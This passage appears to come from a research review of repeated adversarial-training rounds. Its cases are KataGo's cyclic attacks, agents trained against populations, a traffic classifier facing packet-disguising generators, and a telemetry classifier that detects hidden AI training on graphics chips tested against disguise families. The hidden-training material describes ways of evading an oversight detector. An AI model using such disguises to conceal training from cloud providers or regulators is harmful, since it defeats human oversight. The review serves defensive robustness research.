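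Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested whether retraining had failed because the agents met too few opponents. They trained one agent against a population of opponents, alternately training the opponents and the agent. The opponents had the same design and goal and differed only in their random starting parameters. With *n* opponents, training took *n* + 1 times as much computation as self-play.

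In Laser Tag, two players score points by hitting each other with a beam. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to new opponents that had trained for fewer than 15 million steps on average. New opponents needed almost twice as many steps to beat agents trained with a population of 80, but this defence took about 80 times as much training.

The advantage also depended on when the researchers stopped training the attacker. Attackers that kept training for 50 million steps eventually beat the population-trained agents on average, while those facing self-play agents got worse with more training. By that point self-play looked like the better defence, but Czempin and Gleave suggest that training an attacker against self-play agents may be less stable.

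In the second game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to work it out. Population training made the player who has to work it out much more robust, and new opponents needed at least as much training as that player to gain an advantage. Training against two opponents worked as well as training against 16. The researchers suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of overall strategies, so a large population adds little.

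Both games are small. The attack on Simple Push worked only after the researchers added a channel that let the players send each other meaningless messages.

### Nine rounds of Go

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Earlier researchers had trained an opponent that beat KataGo with a cyclic attack, in which KataGo forms a ring of stones, misjudges how safe the ring is and loses it. The opponent is otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat.

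KataGo searches possible continuations before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, and KataGo plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits or more. More search usually helps it against an attack, so a win rate means little without the number of visits.

Tseng and colleagues studied three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack to the program's training. At first, 0.08% of its practice games started from such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent.
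- The researchers alternated between training an opponent and retraining the program for nine rounds. During retraining, the program played 18% of its games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself.
- They trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to see whether KataGo's network design had caused the weakness. This defence involved no adversarial training.

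The table shows how often new opponents beat each program.

| Program | New opponent | Program's visits | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | New kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
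| Nine rounds | Opponent from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the opponents used in training. The program trained on hand-written positions never lost to the original cyclic opponent. In the nine-round experiment, each retrained program beat the previous opponent more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. The final program also beat the opponents from all earlier rounds, so the later rounds had not undone the earlier training.

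Newly trained opponents beat all three defences. Both opponents listed against the nine-round program used cyclic attacks, although the separately trained one had started from an early version that did not. The only new kind of attack in the table made the program give away two stones for no reason, and it worked less well when the program searched more.

The program had therefore learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule. The new attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can learn to defend against the whole class. KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks in February 2024, and by May another variation was winning 56% of games.

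The nine rounds made attacks require more computation. The separately trained opponent used less than 5% as much computation as the program, and it almost always lost once the program had 4,096 visits. The ninth-round opponent could win even when the program searched much more, but it used 26% as much computation as the program.

Some of the apparent progress between rounds came from weak opponents. The opponents from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did fairly badly against the programs they had trained to beat. The ninth-round opponent then beat all the earlier programs, even when those programs used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier opponents had stopped improving too soon.

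### What four rounds did for a traffic classifier

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) studies classifiers that identify the application behind an encrypted connection from its first 30 packets. A censor could use such a classifier to block particular applications. The attacker is a neural network, called the generator, that pads and delays packets so that a blocked application looks like a chosen permitted one.

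Each of the four rounds had three steps:

1. Train a new classifier from scratch on the original data and an equal number of examples from the latest generator, labelled with their true application.
2. Train a new generator from scratch against that classifier, using a substitute model that supplies gradients.
3. Measure how often the new generator succeeds.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier predicts the permitted application the attacker wanted, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong application.

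| Rounds of retraining | Targeted success | Fall since the previous round | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | | 90.2% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 19.6 points | 72.5% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 10.4 points | 63.8% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 5.6 points | 58.2% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 3.3 points | 55.5% |

The figures in the third column, which Wu and colleagues describe as the classifier's gain or recovery in each round, are percentage-point falls in the targeted success rate of a newly trained generator. They do not measure how many old attacks the classifier learned to catch, and 3.3 does not mean that the classifier stopped only 3.3% of attacks in the last round.

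Each fall in the targeted success rate is a little over half the one before. If that pattern continued, the rate would level off at about 39%. Four rounds are too few to rely on this estimate, especially since each classifier trained only on the latest generator's examples. Keeping examples from earlier generators might have led to further improvement.

Each classifier was trained from scratch, without attacks from earlier generators, so the improvement after the first round didn't come from a growing collection of attacks. Perhaps a generator trained to beat a stronger classifier produces better training examples.

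How much retraining helped also depended on the attacker. Against a version of PANTS, Jin and Apostolaki's attack, the targeted success rate fell from 61.5% to 17.8% over the same number of rounds.

These figures overstate what the generator could do on a live connection, because it had all 30 packets before changing the first. When it had to finalise each change before receiving later packets, its targeted success rate against classifiers that had not been retrained averaged 33.2%, compared with 82.0% when it had all 30 from the start.

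Giving the classifier 50 packets instead of 30 reduced targeted success from 82.4% to 43.6%, about as much as four rounds of retraining. With 100 packets, targeted success fell to 26.1%. The classifier remained accurate on ordinary traffic but took longer to decide. The generator still changed only the first 30 packets, so this test did not include an attacker adapted to the longer window.

### Holding out one family of disguises

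The tests so far used fresh attackers. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) instead tested a classifier against methods that were absent from its training, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. The classifier is meant to detect whether a graphics chip is training an AI model, using nine readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use. A cloud provider or regulator might use it to find hidden training runs.

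Over five rounds, the researchers designed 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier on them. They then left out one family at a time, trained on ordinary work and other families, and tested on the one left out. Average accuracy was 92.2% across all 20 and 95.2% without the two white-box families, which the researchers had designed after studying the previous classifier.

The classifier did far worse than its average on some families. It detected at least 90% of the disguised runs in 15 families, but only 59.1% in one of the earliest families and 42.6% in one of the white-box families. After training on a family, it detected 100% of that family's runs.

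Training on more families may have helped the classifier detect unfamiliar ones. For families left out of training, detection ranged from 59% to 100% in the first round and from 98% to 100% for the single-chip disguises of the fourth. In the fifth round, when the attacker could see inside the previous classifier, detection fell to between 43% and 87%. The earlier improvement can't be credited to the number of families alone, because the disguises varied in difficulty and the researchers also gave the classifier new features during the experiment.

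Four of the families also resemble each other because they spread training over several chips, so leaving out one still left three similar ones in the training data. The paper is inconsistent about what that data included. It describes training on all the other families in one place, and only on those from the same or earlier rounds in another.

People designed the held-out attacker families against earlier classifiers, and nobody adjusted them to beat the version under test.

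### When both sides keep adapting

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) models attack and defence as an adversarial Markov game, in which the two sides take turns, each sees only part of the situation, and one side's gain is the other's loss. If one side keeps its policy fixed, the other can use ordinary reinforcement learning to look for the best response.

Their defence monitors the images that people submit, without retraining the classifier. When an image seems to be part of an attack, the defence gives a false answer, the classifier's second choice. An adaptive defence learns how readily to treat an image as part of an attack, and an adaptive attack learns how to search and, if necessary, how to disguise its images.

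The table shows the success rates of two existing attacks, BAGS and HSJA, on CIFAR-10 photographs. Both use only the classifier's labels, and each could submit up to 5,000 images per attempt.

| Attack | Defence | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 5% | 100% |
| Adaptive | None | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary | Fixed | 0% | 7% |
| Adaptive | Fixed | 93% | 85% |
| Ordinary | Adaptive | 0% | 0% |
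| Retrained against the adaptive defence | Adaptive, then held fixed | 30% | 2% |
| Held fixed | Retrained against that attack | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Learning at the same time | 0% to 5% | 1% to 23% |

The attack success rate is higher when the attacker adapted last than when the defender did. In the second-to-last row, for example, the attacker had no chance to respond. When both sides learned together, results varied between runs, and the table gives the best run for each side.

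Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report that the swings eventually levelled off, which they interpret as a sign of equilibrium. This is plausible, but they ran only a few stages, and training two learners at once is not guaranteed to reach one. The defence also works only against attackers who have to query the classifier.

The researchers repeated the tests on an adversarially trained classifier. Without monitoring, the adaptive BAGS attack still succeeded every time, but it needed changes about 60% larger. When the adaptive defence monitored queries, adversarial training reduced the success rate of retrained BAGS attacks from 30% to 9%. Combining adversarial training with query monitoring therefore worked better than using either alone.

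### Rounds, numbers and diversity

*NetGuise* gives the clearest estimate of the effect of extra rounds, because the amount of training data stayed the same. The first round cut the success rate of targeted attacks by 19.6 percentage points, and the next three together cut it by 19.3. Hamm and Mehra's classifier improved much more over 80 rounds of FGSM, but FGSM is a far weaker attack. In Go, the extra rounds mainly made it harder to find a successful opponent.

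Training against more attackers helped most clearly in Laser Tag, where larger populations delayed successful attacks, though with diminishing returns. In Simple Push, going from 2 opponents to 16 made no clear difference. These opponents all had the same goal and learned in the same way, so the results show the effect of adding similar attackers. Attackers with different capabilities are harder to combine in training, as the higher error rates in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments show.

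None of these experiments varied diversity while keeping the number of attackers fixed. Diverse examples may have helped the detectors in *REPLICANT*. But in Go, a program trained on several kinds of ring still could not handle the next kind, so small variations on one attack may not be diverse enough.

Computation limits the variety of attacks that developers can train against. In the nine-round Go experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them. Because their programs needed relatively little computation to learn to resist each known attack, Tseng and colleagues recommend developing more efficient ways to find many different attacks.
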